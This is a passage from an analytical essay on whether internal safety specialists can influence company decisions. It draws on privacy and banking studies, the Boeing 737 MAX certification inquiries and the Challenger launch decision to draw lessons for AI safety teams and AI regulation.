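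According to the publisher's summary of Bamberger and Mulligan's *Privacy on the Ground* (2024 edition), companies had the strongest privacy practices in Germany and the United States, where regulation was more ambiguous. Companies in France and Spain, where the rules were more definite, tended towards compliance processes. A plausible reason is that executives need a specialist's judgement when the law leaves them unsure what is enough, but need only someone to follow the rules when those are definite. This remains a guess, because the study covers five countries that differ in many other ways.

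It also seems to contradict Edelman, who thought that ambiguity let employers substitute offices and policies for real change. Both findings can hold if the effect of ambiguity depends on how the authorities judge compliance. A company facing an ambiguous law needs people who can prevent harm if a regulator looks at what happened to the public, but it needs only a policy and an office if judges accept those as sufficient.

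On that reading, the American state laws on AI give safety staff only moderate help, since they mostly require a company to follow its own framework. Staff who get a definite promise into that framework can at least cite it in later arguments. The European code of practice may help them more, because the AI Office can question a company's reasons for considering a risk acceptable.

None of these studies counted how many hours specialists moved from substantive work to paperwork. A record of how a safety team spent its time before and after SB 53 took effect in January 2026 would be better evidence on AI than any comparison with privacy or the pulp industry.

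### Whether safety staff give a company cover

Critics argue that safety staff can do harm even when they mean well. If legislators and the public see respected researchers working on safety inside a company, they may conclude that it can regulate itself and lose interest in stricter law. The company then gains a reputation for caution without giving up much. Defenders reply that the models would be built anyway, and that without these employees companies would test them less and release them with weaker safeguards.

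The two sides are partly talking about different effects, on the law in the objection and on the company's conduct in the reply. A safety team could improve its company's conduct and weaken the law at the same time.

The banking study is the closest thing to a test of conduct. Ellul and Yerramilli considered whether banks appointed risk managers "merely to satisfy bank supervisors" and left real power with traders and executives. If that were generally true, the strength of risk management should have had no connection with later losses, but the two were connected. This supports the defenders only where specialists have power. In 1994, 40 percent of the banks had a chief risk officer, and by 2008 all did. Even in 2009, fewer than half had a risk officer among their five best-paid executives. By the time of the crisis, nobody could tell a careful bank from a reckless one from the job title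 alone, and an AI company's announcement that it has appointed a head of safety deserves similar caution.

Edelman's work is the critics' best evidence on law. Judges gave employers credit for having equal-opportunity offices, so the offices weakened the law in practice. A court or regulator could treat an AI safety team the same way.

The pulp industry is a counterexample. After activists targeted a forestry company in British Columbia in 1988, it announced that it would rebuild its mill to a much cleaner standard and spent about $1 billion. According to Kagan and colleagues, the province still tightened its pollution limits in May 1989, and in 1991 it ordered mills to eliminate a class of chlorine pollutants by the end of 2002. The company's voluntary effort did not satisfy the public, perhaps because Greenpeace kept up its campaign and anyone could test the water.

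Whether the cover effect outweighs the benefit of a safety team depends on how likely the team is to delay a stricter law. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the team prevents 6 harmful decisions a year and the law would prevent 20. If the team's presence delays the law by a year with probability p, the delay allows an expected 20p harmful decisions, so the team does more good than harm as long as p is below 0.3. That limit would be higher if the law worked badly without skilled people inside the company to carry it out, which seems likely for rules that depend on testing models.

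None of the studies gives a value of p for AI. California, New York, Illinois and the European Union all passed AI safety laws while the leading developers employed safety teams, so the teams did not prevent legislation altogether. Without the teams, those laws might have come sooner or been stricter. It would help to know whether legislators who weakened a bill cited the companies' own safety work as a reason.

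## Boeing's 737 MAX: warnings that did not change a certified design

Accident inquiries can show at what point a particular warning stopped being passed on or acted on, though they are poor evidence of how often specialists win arguments. The inquiries into Boeing's 737 MAX airliner are especially useful for tracing warnings because investigators obtained years of internal emails written before the crashes.

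The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), the American regulator, certified the 737 MAX in March 2017. On October 29, 2018, a 737 MAX flown by the Indonesian airline Lion Air crashed into the sea, killing all 189 people on board. An Ethiopian Airlines 737 MAX crashed on March 10, 2019, killing 157. In both cases a faulty sensor caused flight-control software to push the nose down repeatedly until the pilots lost control.

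The most detailed account is the House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure's *The Design, Development & Certification of the Boeing 737 MAX* (2020). In an 18-month inquiry, committee staff received about 600,000 pages of records and conducted two dozen official interviews. Democratic staff wrote the report, and the committee's Republicans called it "partisan", according to Airline Weekly's *737 MAX Accidents 'Horrific Culmination' of Boeing, FAA Missteps, House Says*. But much of the report's evidence is Boeing's own correspondence, and an international panel of aviation authorities and the inspector general of the US Department of Transportation reached similar conclusions about why the FAA misunderstood the software.

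### How Boeing employees certify Boeing aircraft

Under delegated certification, the FAA lets a manufacturer's employees approve parts of a design on its behalf. During the 737 MAX project these employees were called authorised representatives. The process has four main steps:

1. Boeing submits plans for showing that each part of the aircraft meets the regulations.
2. The FAA decides which items to review itself and which to delegate.
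3. Boeing's engineers run tests and write safety analyses. For delegated items, authorised representatives check this work and decide whether the design complies.
4. The FAA reviews the representatives' work, concentrating on the greatest risks, and issues the certificate.

The FAA has delegated work in some form for more than 50 years, and regulators in other countries do the same, because a manufacturer's engineers know its products best. American airlines also had a very good safety record under delegation, with one passenger death from 2010 to 2018.

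The FAA used to appoint individual representatives, who dealt regularly with a contact at the agency. Under a system the FAA adopted in 2005 and fully introduced in 2009, Boeing appointed them itself. Boeing paid and supervised its roughly 1,500 representatives, and placed managers and advisers between them and the FAA. One engineer who had worked under both systems told the Seattle Times that representatives used to know they would lose their livelihood if they didn't decide as the FAA would, and that this check no longer existed.

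The FAA office that oversaw Boeing had only 24 engineers. In 2013 the agency delegated 28 of 87 certification tasks on the 737 MAX to Boeing, and by November 2016 it had delegated 79 of 91. At first it kept approval of the two safety analyses that covered the software later involved in the crashes. In December 2016 it accepted one and delegated the approval to Boeing. In January 2017 it rejected the other because some information needed correcting, and at the same time delegated approval of the corrected version. It certified the aircraft two months later.

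### The software and its single sensor

Boeing wanted to compete quickly with a more fuel-efficient Airbus, so it modified the existing 737 instead of designing a new aircraft. The new engines were too large for the old position, so engineers mounted them further forward and higher up. From there, engine thrust could push the nose up even more when it was already at a steep angle to the oncoming air, and in one test manoeuvre the controls felt lighter than FAA rules allowed.

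Boeing corrected this with software called the Maneuvering Characteristics Augmentation System (MCAS). When a sensor showed a steep angle, MCAS moved the horizontal stabilizer, a movable surface on the tail, to bring the nose down. The aircraft had two of these sensors, but MCAS used only one at a time. If that sensor wrongly showed a steep angle, MCAS could push the nose down in normal flight, and do so again after the pilots corrected it.

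Boeing had already put a safer version of the MCAS flight-control software on a refuelling tanker for the US Air Force. It used at least two sensors, had limited power and moved the stabilizer only once per activation. Pilots could deactivate it by pulling back on the controls. A lack of technical knowledge therefore probably doesn't explain the 737 MAX's design.

MCAS also became more powerful during development. It originally worked only at high speed, in conditions that commercial flights rarely meet, and could move the stabilizer by at most 0.6 degrees. Test pilots then found that the aircraft handled poorly near a stall at lower speeds. In March 2016 Boeing allowed MCAS to work at those speeds too, and raised the limit to 2.5 degrees. Boeing did not repeat its analysis of what would happen if one or more components failed.

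How much backup a system needs depends on how serious its failure would be. Boeing's hazard assessment did not rate an unwanted activation of MCAS as serious enough to require a second sensor, and Boeing expected pilots to regain control of the aircraft. FAA guidance assumed they would respond within four seconds. Under separate FAA guidance, the failure of a single component should never cause a catastrophe. A single sensor was therefore acceptable only if pilots could regain control as Boeing expected.

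The day before the Lion Air crash, the same aircraft had the same fault. An off-duty pilot in the cockpit recognised the problem and told the crew which switches would cut power to the stabilizer, and they landed safely. The captain did not record their use of those switches, so the next day's pilots lacked information that might have saved them. Pilots could overcome the fault, as Boeing assumed, but this crew had help from someone who happened to be there.

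### Avoiding simulator training

Boeing wanted pilots of the previous 737 to move to the MAX without training in a flight simulator. The FAA has five levels of training for such moves, from Level A, which can consist of reading a bulletin, to Level E, which requires a full simulator or an aircraft. Boeing aimed for Level B, which pilots can complete on a computer. Michael Teal, the chief project engineer, told the committee that this was a "design objective".

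In 2011 Boeing agreed to cut the price of each aircraft for Southwest Airlines by at least $1 million if the FAA required simulator training. Southwest had ordered 200 and had an option to buy 191 more, so avoiding the requirement could save Boeing between $200 million and nearly $400 million with this customer alone.

The goal influenced what Boeing built. In February 2013 an engineer raised the idea of a synthetic airspeed indicator, which computes the aircraft's speed for comparison with the measured speed. Boeing's 787 already had one. Managers rejected the idea because of its cost and because it might have led to simulator training. Curtis Ewbank, a Boeing engineer, filed an internal complaint about the rejection in 2019, after the second crash, and the Seattle Times reported it that October. It is uncertain whether the indicator would have prevented either crash. The 2013 emails are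 better evidence of Boeing's reasons than Ewbank's complaint because they predate the crashes.

It also influenced how Boeing described MCAS. In May 2013 Teal listed MCAS among the things that could raise the level of training. A few weeks later, a group of employees planned to call it MCAS inside the company but describe it to outsiders as an addition to the existing "speed trim" system. According to the minutes, "there may be a greater certification and training impact" if they emphasised that it was new. An authorised representative, whose job was to act for the FAA, agreed to the plan.

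In a September 2020 letter to the committee, Boeing replied that it had repeatedly told the FAA, foreign regulators and customers about MCAS, by name and as a new system. The committee accepts that Boeing did not hide MCAS from regulators but objects to how Boeing presented it. The international panel's report, the Joint Authorities Technical Review's *Boeing 737 MAX Flight Control System* (2019), supports that objection. The panel found that Boeing's certification documents would not have made FAA technical staff aware of key details, and that Boeing had not updated some of the documents after it extended MCAS to low speeds.

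Pilots knew even less about MCAS. On March 30, 2016, a few hours after managers approved the more powerful version, Boeing asked the FAA for permission to remove MCAS from the flight crew manual. The FAA official who agreed did not know that MCAS had been made more powerful, although FAA test pilots in another office did. The committee could not establish whether Boeing had coordinated the approval and the request, or whether the employee who made the request knew about the more powerful version. Dennis Muilenburg, then Boeing's chief executive, told Congress in 2019 that the manuals were meant to contain what pilots needed to fly the aircraft, without extra detail about its systems. A senior Boeing engineer said at the same hearing that pilots did want more information and that Boeing would add it.

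The FAA provisionally approved Level B training in August 2016 and estimated it would take about two hours. In March 2017, Boeing's chief technical pilot wrote of possible simulator training, "Boeing will not allow that to happen."

Boeing was therefore aiming for the legal minimum while also trying to keep that minimum low. This puts an engineer with a safety proposal in a difficult position, because even a cheap improvement can become expensive if it leads the regulator to ask for more training.

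### Where each warning stopped

Boeing employees noticed the main faults in MCAS years before the crashes. When the FAA later reviewed the aircraft, the first two safety issues it listed were MCAS's reliance on a single sensor and its repeated activation, both of which Boeing staff had raised.

The earliest evidence came from a simulator test in November 2012, when a Boeing test pilot took more than 10 seconds to respond to an unwanted activation of the MCAS flight-control software and found the result "catastrophic". Boeing recorded this in six versions of an internal document between 2015 and 2018, along with a typical reaction time of about four seconds. At least four authorised representatives knew of the finding. Boeing confirmed that it had no record of sharing the document with the FAA and said no rule required it to.

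A professional test pilot had reacted slowly, and airline crews would not know that MCAS existed. That was a good reason to run more tests, although one slow reaction does not show that airline pilots would usually be slow. The version of the document dated March 30, 2016, the day managers approved the more powerful MCAS, contained both the new 2.5-degree limit and the 10-second finding.

On December 17, 2015, an authorised representative emailed colleagues to ask whether the aircraft was "vulnerable to single AOA [angle of attack] sensor failures", but Boeing kept the single sensor.

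In June 2016 a test pilot had trouble controlling the aircraft because MCAS kept activating. An adviser to the authorised representatives asked what would happen if the sensor data were wrong, and a colleague replied that MCAS would shut down immediately, which it did not do in either crash. Another engineer asked whether the repeated activation was a safety or certification issue. A colleague answered, "I don't think this is safety", but added that a pilot who kept fighting MCAS could gradually end up with the stabilizer far out of position, which is roughly what happened to both crews.

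An engineer had described a way to lose control of the aircraft. Boeing reviewed the problem, made minor adjustments and concluded that there was "No real requirement violation". This is a clear example of minimum-compliance culture, because Boeing judged a safety problem by whether the design met the requirements.

These warnings apparently never reached Teal, who approved the design. He told the committee in 2020 that when he approved the more powerful MCAS, he did not know that it used one sensor, that it could activate repeatedly, or that a test pilot had reacted so slowly. He relied on the engineers' advice, but none of them formally reported to him. His account deserves more caution than the emails because he was an executive speaking after a disaster.

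Ed Pierson, who supervised production at the 737 factory in Renton, Washington, did get his warning to a senior manager. In June 2018 he wrote to Scott Campbell, the general manager of the 737 programme, that schedule pressure was harming quality and that he was hesitant to put his own family on a Boeing aircraft. They met five weeks later. Pierson later testified that he told Campbell the military would stop production over such problems, and that Campbell replied, "The military is not a profit-making organization." Boeing continued to increase production.

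Pierson wrote his email before the crashes, but his account of the meeting comes from testimony he gave in December 2019. He was also warning about a danger other than the design of MCAS. The sensor that failed on the Lion Air flight was a refurbished replacement that a mechanic in Indonesia had fitted the day before.

| Concern | Evidence from before the crashes | Account given afterwards | Where it stopped |
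|---|---|---|---|
| Slow reaction in the simulator, 2012 | Email and six versions of a Boeing document | Teal said he did not know | Engineers and authorised representatives |
| Synthetic airspeed indicator, 2013 | Emails | Ewbank's complaint, 2019 | Managers rejected it |
| Single faulty sensor, 2015 | Email | Teal said he did not know | Colleagues of the authorised representative |
| Repeated activation and wrong sensor data, 2016 | Emails | Teal said he did not know | Engineers and test pilots, after minor adjustments |
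| Quality problems in the factory, 2018 | Pierson's email | Pierson's testimony about the meeting, 2019 | General manager of the 737 programme |

Managers rejected the airspeed proposal and, by Pierson's account, the factory warning. The three concerns about MCAS seem to have stopped at lower levels of the company, where nobody had the authority to change the basic design.

It is less clear what the FAA would have done with full knowledge of MCAS. The Joint Authorities Technical Review believed that fully informed FAA specialists would probably have required a formal paper on the system, and that this would have exposed the danger. The FAA produced 88 such papers on the 737 MAX, none of them specifically about MCAS. However, the agency learned much more after the Lion Air crash and still let the aircraft fly while Boeing worked on the software. In December 2018, three months before the second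 crash, it estimated that without a fix there could be 15 more fatal crashes over the lifetime of the fleet, killing more than 2,900 people. It said repeatedly that it lacked the data to justify grounding the aircraft.

### Undue pressure

An authorised representative, a company employee who certifies designs on the regulator's behalf, may hesitate to challenge a design if the company also decides on their next promotion. In aviation, interference with these employees is called undue pressure.

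Boeing surveyed its authorised representatives in November 2016, four months before the FAA certified the 737 MAX, and a whistleblower later gave the results to the committee. Of those who responded, 39 percent perceived undue pressure and 29 percent worried about the consequences of reporting it. The committee describes the first result inconsistently, saying variously that these representatives "perceived" undue pressure, perceived "potential" undue pressure, or experienced it. The percentages may not represent everyone surveyed, because people under pressure may have been more eager than others to respond, or more afraid to.

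Teal and Keith Leverkuhn, the general manager of the 737 MAX programme, told the committee that they knew about the survey, but they dismissed the idea that undue pressure was a significant issue. However, the Joint Authorities Technical Review found signs of undue pressure and suggested that conflicting priorities might be the cause. In November 2018 the FAA began a formal compliance action against Boeing over undue pressure, for reasons unrelated to the Lion Air crash, and it opened further investigations in 2019 and 2020.

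Still, fear does not seem to be the main reason the FAA never heard the concerns about MCAS. According to the committee, colleagues explained the concerns away, and no rule required the representatives to pass them on. Under Boeing's procedures, representatives could contact the FAA directly only about technical questions on how to show compliance. A representative worried about a design that broke no rule had no obvious way to tell the FAA.

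### A compliant aircraft that crashed twice

After the crashes, both Boeing and the FAA suggested that the certification of the 737 MAX had complied with the regulations. The committee saw this as a further problem, because the rules are inadequate if an aircraft model can comply with them and still crash twice within five months.

Other reviews largely confirm that Boeing complied with the rules. In a draft report from February 2019, the FAA found gaps in what Boeing had told it about MCAS but identified no "noncompliances". The inspector general concluded in 2021 that Boeing and the FAA had followed the established process, but that weaknesses in the FAA's guidance had led to a significant misunderstanding of MCAS, according to Centre for Aviation's *US DoT finds weaknesses in US FAA certification and delegation processes* (2021). For example, the guidance did not adequately cover new technology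 in existing aircraft models, according to a passage AVweb quotes from the inspector general's report.

One clear exception was an alert that should have warned pilots when the two sensors disagreed, but did not work on more than 80 percent of the aircraft. Boeing blamed its software supplier, but its own tests in 2015 had missed the fault. Boeing discovered the problem in August 2017, and an authorised representative then agreed to delay the repair until 2020. Boeing did not tell the FAA or the airlines until after the Lion Air crash. The FAA's acting head explained that safety regulations did not require the alert, but that once it was part of the approved design, every aircraft had to have a working one. The American AI laws similarly require developers to keep the promises in their own safety frameworks.

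Boeing's internal requirements were stricter than the regulations in at least one respect. Boeing required that MCAS not have "any objectionable interaction with the piloting of the airplane". The committee found that MCAS broke this requirement in both crashes. Boeing had never checked the final design against the requirement thoroughly enough to find the problem.

Congress passed a bipartisan reform law in 2020. Shepardson (2021) reported for Reuters that the FAA had agreed to carry out all 14 of the inspector general's recommendations.

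### Whether engineers with more power would have prevented the crashes

The case offers little evidence about engineers who can stop a project because it is dangerous. Authorised representatives could refuse to approve a design that broke the regulations, but this gave them no clear power over one that complied. Their job was to judge compliance, so those who stayed silent about MCAS may have thought they were doing it properly. AI safety staff, by contrast, are supposed to look for dangers whether or not a law mentions them.

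The inquiries also looked for warnings that failed to change the design. Boeing's engineers probably found and fixed many other faults in the 737 MAX before it flew, but investigators had no reason to count them, so the case cannot show how often Boeing acted on its engineers' warnings.

Even formal authority might not have been enough. FAA engineers objected to a change in lightning protection on Boeing's 787 and to the design of a rudder cable on the 737 MAX. FAA managers overruled them both times, even though the engineers did not work for Boeing and the agency had the legal power to withhold approval.

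Direct access to Teal might have helped the representative who asked about the single sensor in 2015. If Teal had understood the danger, he might have ordered a second sensor, as Boeing had done on the tanker. But managers had already rejected the airspeed indicator because of its cost and the risk that pilots would need simulator training, and they could have rejected a redesign of MCAS for the same reasons.

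## Challenger: engineers heard and overruled

The warnings about the 737 MAX apparently never reached the executive who approved its design, but the engineers who opposed launching the space shuttle Challenger did reach managers who could have stopped it. The managers discussed the objection with them for about two hours on the evening before the launch, then went ahead. On January 28, 1986, Challenger broke apart 73 seconds after lift-off, killing all seven people on board.

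A presidential commission chaired by William Rogers, a former secretary of state, questioned most of the participants within weeks of the disaster. The commission's *Report of the Presidential Commission on the Space Shuttle Challenger Accident* (1986) quotes their testimony at length. The engineers' charts and the final faxed recommendation survive, but accounts of what people said that evening come mostly from what they remembered afterward, and those accounts conflict on some important points.

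### Why cold mattered

Two solid-fuel boosters lifted the shuttle off the pad. Morton Thiokol, a contractor in Utah, built them under the supervision of NASA's Marshall Space Flight Center in Alabama. Crews at the Kennedy Space Center in Florida stacked each booster from four segments. Two rubber rings, called O-rings, sealed each joint between segments to keep burning gas from escaping.

The seal had to form in a fraction of a second:

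1. At ignition, rising pressure bent the steel casing and widened the gap that the rings had to close.
2. The rings, which the joint had been squeezing, sprang back towards their round shape and stayed in contact with the steel.
3. Gas pressure pushed the first ring into the gap and sealed it.

If the first ring was slow to seal, hot gas could get past it (engineers called this blow-by) and burn the rubber away. The second ring was a backup, but the widening gap could pull the steel away from it too.

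The Rogers Commission found that a compressed rubber ring sprang back five times faster at 75°F than at 30°F. Roger Boisjoly, a Thiokol engineer who worked on the seals, compared using a cold ring to pushing a brick, rather than a sponge, into a crack. At launch the air was 36°F, and the coldest part of the joint that failed was about 28°F. Smoke came out of that joint less than a second after ignition. A flame appeared there at about 58 seconds, and the escaping gas then broke open the shuttle's main fuel tank.

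The Commission blamed a faulty design that was too sensitive to temperature and to other factors, including the exact dimensions of the segments and the effects of reusing them.

### Accepting more and more damage

In a 1977 test, pressure opened the joint, although Thiokol had predicted that it would close. Thiokol did not expect serious trouble. Leon Ray, an engineer at Marshall, called leaving the design unchanged "unacceptable". He then wrote two memos, which his branch chief signed in 1978 and 1979. The first warned of hot gas leaks and "catastrophic failure". The Rogers Commission found no reply to either memo.

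Hot gas first burned an O-ring in flight in November 1981, on the shuttle's second mission. Nobody had expected gas to touch the rings. A year later, Marshall accepted that the backup ring might not work and reclassified the joint as a part whose failure could by itself destroy the shuttle. NASA's rules required a backup for such a part, so in March 1983 headquarters waived the rule.

After more damage in 1984, Thiokol calculated that gas could burn away at most 0.090 inches of a ring. In a test, a ring with 0.095 inches missing had still sealed. NASA accepted further damage because of this margin, which was only about 5 percent. Later tests showed that a ring could still seal with 0.125 inches missing.

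The coldest shuttle launch before Challenger's final flight was in January 1985, with the joints at 53°F. Gas got past the first ring in two joints and left soot that Boisjoly described as jet black. Thiokol told Marshall that cold made this more likely, but concluded that the condition was "not desirable but is acceptable". By the most senior review before the next flight, an 18-page briefing had shrunk to one page that did not mention temperature.

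In April 1985, an O-ring in a booster's nozzle joint eroded by 0.171 inches, almost twice the supposed maximum. It never sealed, but the backup ring held. Lawrence Mulloy, who managed the boosters at Marshall, then imposed a launch constraint, which required managers to resolve the problem or justify flying with it before each launch. He waived the constraint for the next six flights and for Challenger's final flight.

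On July 31, 1985, Boisjoly wrote to Robert Lund, Thiokol's vice president of engineering. He warned that the same failure could happen in a joint between segments, where the backup ring was less reliable, and that the result would be "a catastrophe of the highest order". He asked for a team to work on the problem full time, and Lund announced one three weeks later. The team made slow progress. In October another engineer, Robert Ebeling, began a report on its work with the word "HELP!" and complained that the team was "constantly being delayed by every possible means".

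Boisjoly's warning therefore led to some change, but his memo had not asked NASA to stop flying. In August, Thiokol and Marshall managers told NASA headquarters that the shuttle could safely fly while work on the seals continued. Ebeling came to believe that Thiokol should ship no more boosters until it had fixed the seals, but testified that he had said so "not to the right people". In December, Thiokol asked Marshall to mark the unsolved problem as closed. Brian Russell, the engineer who drafted the request, later said he did it "because I was asked to do it". Allan McDonald, who ran Thiokol's booster motor project and would soon argue against the launch, had passed the request on to NASA.

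### The evening of January 27, 1986

On the afternoon before the launch, Ebeling learned that the temperature might fall to 18°F overnight and gathered Boisjoly and other engineers. He then telephoned McDonald, who was at Kennedy for the launch. McDonald asked for Lund to be involved and wanted the outcome to be "an engineering decision, not a program management decision". Boisjoly recalled in *Telecon Meeting* that the memory of inspecting the blackened joints from the January 1985 flight drove him that day.

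Marshall's managers came away from a first call at 5:45 p.m. with different impressions. Judson Lovingood, the deputy manager of Marshall's shuttle projects office, thought Thiokol wanted a delay and suggested alerting the head of the shuttle programme. His boss, Stanley Reinartz, thought Thiokol was only raising questions and decided not to alert the programme head.

The main teleconference began at about 8:45 p.m. and linked Utah, Alabama and Florida. Thiokol's engineers went through the history of damaged rings and their laboratory tests. Boisjoly argued that cold would slow the seal and pointed to the soot from the 53°F flight. Someone objected that gas had also passed a ring on a flight at 75°F. Boisjoly replied that the damage on the colder flight had been much worse, but he could not quantify the danger when asked.

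Lund then presented Thiokol's recommendation not to launch with the O-rings below 53°F, the lowest temperature of any earlier flight. Mulloy asked Joe Kilminster, who ran Thiokol's booster programme, for his view, and Kilminster supported the engineers.

The managers from Marshall disagreed. Mulloy argued that the data gave no reason to abandon the existing case for flying. George Hardy, Marshall's deputy director of science and engineering, said he was "appalled" by the recommendation but would not launch against the contractor's advice. Thiokol could therefore have stopped the launch that evening by repeating its recommendation.

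At some point Mulloy also asked whether Thiokol wanted him to wait until April to launch. He later told the Rogers Commission that the remark had been taken out of context, and that he had objected because Thiokol wanted to invent a new launch rule the night before a launch, after 24 flights under the existing rules.

At about 10:30 p.m., Kilminster asked for five minutes to talk privately. Mulloy insisted that the break was Thiokol's idea. McDonald, however, had testified that Thiokol "was directed to reassess all the data", and the Rogers Commission read that testimony back at a later hearing. Before the break, McDonald asked Kilminster to consider Hardy's point that the backup ring should be in position to seal. Hardy took this comment as support for launching, although McDonald spent the break arguing for a delay.

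The private discussion in Utah lasted about half an hour. Jerry Mason, the senior manager present, began by saying they needed to make a management decision. Boisjoly and a colleague, Arnold Thompson, kept objecting. Thompson sketched the joint on a pad for the managers, and Boisjoly showed them photographs of the soot. Both gave up when they felt nobody was listening. According to Boisjoly, no engineer spoke in favour of launching, before or after the break.

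Mason then told Lund to take off his engineering hat and put on his management hat. Lund, Mason, Kilminster and a fourth manager agreed to recommend the launch. They relied on the backup ring and on tests in which a ring had sealed despite losing much more rubber than any ring had lost in previous joints of this kind.

Kilminster read out the new recommendation at about 11 p.m. and conceded that the evidence on temperature was inconclusive. Reinartz asked whether anyone disagreed, and nobody on the line spoke. Hardy asked for the recommendation in writing. McDonald, by his own account, refused to sign it, so Kilminster signed and faxed it from Utah. Mulloy told the Commission that he knew of no request for McDonald's signature, and that Kilminster normally signed such documents.

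McDonald kept arguing after the call. He told Mulloy and Reinartz that he would not want to explain to a board of inquiry why he had approved the flight. He also urged them to wait because of ice on the launch pad and rough seas where ships were to recover the boosters. They replied that the decision was not his concern and that they would pass on his points as advice.

### From proving it safe to proving it unsafe

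Before a flight, Thiokol normally had to show that its boosters were ready, but that evening its engineers were trying to show that the boosters would fail. Lund recognised the change only several days later. "We had to prove to them that we weren't ready," he told the Commission, and Thiokol could not prove that the motor would fail.

The burden of proof matters most when the evidence is weak. As an invented example, suppose NASA accepts at most a 2 percent chance that a joint will fail, and the evidence puts the chance somewhere between 1 and 30 percent. If the engineers must show that the risk is below 2 percent, they can't, and the shuttle stays on the ground. If they must show that the risk is above 2 percent, they can't do that either, and the shuttle flies.

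No shuttle had flown with joints colder than 53°F, so the engineers had little evidence about how the joints would behave at 28°F. Normally they had to show that a launch was safe, and this lack of evidence would have been a reason to wait. This time they were expected to show that it was unsafe, so the lack of evidence counted against them, and Boisjoly's admission that he could not quantify the danger made his warning easier to dismiss.

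The next morning, Rockwell, which built the part of the shuttle that carried the crew, had its own concern that ice on the launch tower might damage the shuttle's heat-resistant tiles. Rocco Petrone, the head of its shuttle division, told his managers at Kennedy to make sure NASA understood that Rockwell did not consider the launch safe. At the meeting, one of them said only that Rockwell could not assure NASA that the launch was safe. NASA's director of shuttle engineering did not take this as an objection to launching. The Commission found Rockwell's recommendation ambiguous, but also criticised NASA for appearing to require proof that the launch was unsafe. The ice did not cause the accident.

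An AI safety team would be in a similar position if executives planned to release a model unless the team could prove it dangerous. Proving danger would be hardest for abilities that no earlier model had, because the team would have no record of harm to cite.

### The written limits on temperature

NASA had no written limit on the temperature of the booster joints, so Challenger's launch did not break one. The head of the ice inspection team confirmed to the Rogers Commission that no requirement covered the temperature of that part of the boosters. His crew measured about 8°F on the surface of the right-hand booster and did not report it.

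In his testimony, launch director Gene Thomas cited a figure of 31°F in the launch criteria. An article in The Space Review traces that figure to a general 1973 requirement that vehicles be able to operate at such temperatures, and argues that NASA had no temperature limit for launches in effect. The air was at 36°F, so the launch complied whether or not the limit applied.

The boosters' specification gave a temperature range of 40°F to 90°F, but McDonald and Mulloy disagreed about what it covered. Mulloy applied it to the average temperature of the fuel, which was well within the range at about 57°F. McDonald thought it should cover every part of the booster. He called Mulloy's reading "asinine" because such a large mass of fuel would hardly cool even after hours of extreme cold. On McDonald's reading, the joints were outside the range Thiokol had tested.

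| What the limit covered | Minimum | At launch |
|---|---|---|
| Air, if a limit applied at all | 31°F | 36°F |
| Average temperature of the booster fuel | 40°F | 57°F |
| Booster joints | None | About 28°F at the coldest point |

Like the 737 MAX, Challenger met the written requirements on the point that turned out to matter most, and the engineers were asking managers to go beyond them. NASA's later launch rules did set minimum temperatures.

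### Who was not told

The objection reached some of the people deciding whether to launch, but not the most senior ones. Mulloy reported to Reinartz, who reported to Arnold Aldrich, the manager of the shuttle programme. Aldrich reported to Jesse Moore, the head of space flight at NASA headquarters.

| Who | What they knew before the launch |
|---|---|
| Thiokol's four managers in Utah | They heard the engineers' objections in person |
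| Mulloy, Reinartz and Hardy | They heard the advice to wait and Thiokol's reversal, but not the private discussion |
| William Lucas, director of Marshall | Mulloy and Reinartz told him at 5 a.m. that Thiokol had raised a concern and settled it |
| Aldrich, Moore and Thomas | Nobody told them about the objection |

Thiokol's managers therefore overruled their engineers, but the officials with final authority over the launch never heard the engineers' objections. The Rogers Commission thought it "highly unlikely" that these officials would have launched if they had known all the facts. Thomas testified that he would have waited for 53°F, and Lucas said he would have objected if he had known how many engineers were opposed. Officials have an obvious reason to give such answers after a disaster, and headquarters had approved earlier flights despite knowing about damaged rings.

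Mulloy telephoned Aldrich late that night. A written launch criterion covered conditions in the recovery area, so he reported that rough seas might prevent the ships from recovering the boosters' parachutes. He did not mention the O-rings. He later explained that no criterion covered them and that he considered the matter resolved at his level of management.

### Did the managers gamble or follow the rules?

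The sociologist Diane Vaughan gives the best-known defence of the managers' good faith in *The Challenger Launch Decision* (1996). She began with the common view that NASA's managers had knowingly taken a risk and broken rules to keep to their schedule. After studying NASA's records and interviewing participants, she concluded that the managers had mostly followed the rules, and that the case was disturbing for that reason.

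Her explanation is the normalization of deviance, the gradual acceptance of a known fault as normal because it has not yet caused disaster. In her account, engineers repeatedly found unexpected damage over several years, formally recorded it as a risk, analysed it and judged it acceptable, and the shuttle flew again. Each judgement became the standard for the next. Pressure to keep flying, she argues, had become so ordinary that it shaped what people considered reasonable without anyone having to decide to put the schedule first. Paperwork and separate levels of management also kept senior officials from seeing the whole pattern.

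The history of the joint fits this account well, and Thiokol's engineers took part in it too. Boisjoly testified that the rings' performance in tests had been his "comfort basis" for continuing to fly in normal conditions, and McDonald had asked NASA to close the problem. Mulloy's call to his superior, Aldrich, at 11:30 p.m. about parachutes also suggests that he was following rules, since a manager hiding a gamble would have had little reason to make it.

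The Rogers Commission put more weight on customer pressure. It concluded that Thiokol's managers reversed themselves "at the urging of Marshall" and against their engineers' views to accommodate a major customer. Boisjoly had warned in July 1985 that NASA might give the booster contract to a competitor if Thiokol didn't solve the problem in time. The physicist Richard Feynman, a member of the Commission, compared the repeated flights to Russian roulette, in which surviving one round makes the next seem safer. *Power to Explore*, NASA's history of Marshall, summarises the findings as showing that managers at both organisations knew, or should have known, that the joints were hazardous.

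The participants' accounts of the pressure differ. Boisjoly felt that managers were under a lot of pressure. Mason testified that NASA's remarks made little difference to his thinking, and that he and Lund remembered a calm, rational discussion. But Lund admitted that the criticism had made him wonder what he had missed.

Vaughan's account explains the years before the launch better than the idea of a deliberate gamble does. Losing a shuttle would have hurt everyone involved far more than a delay, and Thiokol first suggested waiting only until noon or the afternoon. Her claim that managers followed the rules is less convincing for the launch constraint. NASA required managers to report such constraints to Aldrich's level, and nobody at Marshall did. Customer pressure also seems the most likely reason for Thiokol's reversal, because its managers learned almost nothing new about the effects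 of cold during that half hour.

Normalization may be harder for AI companies to guard against than knowingly taking a risk. Executives who know they are taking a risk can recognise a warning, but those who have released several models with the same known fault, without harm, may sincerely believe that the fault is safe, and so may their safety staff. Investigators of the 2003 loss of the shuttle Columbia found the same pattern at NASA.

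### Tufte's criticism of the charts

In *Visual Explanations* (1997), Edward Tufte, an expert on the display of data, put part of the blame on the engineers. He argued that they had reached the right conclusion but displayed their evidence so badly that it persuaded nobody. None of their charts plotted damage against temperature for every flight. The danger looks obvious on the graph Tufte drew, which does this and extends to the temperature forecast for the launch, far lower than at any previous launch.

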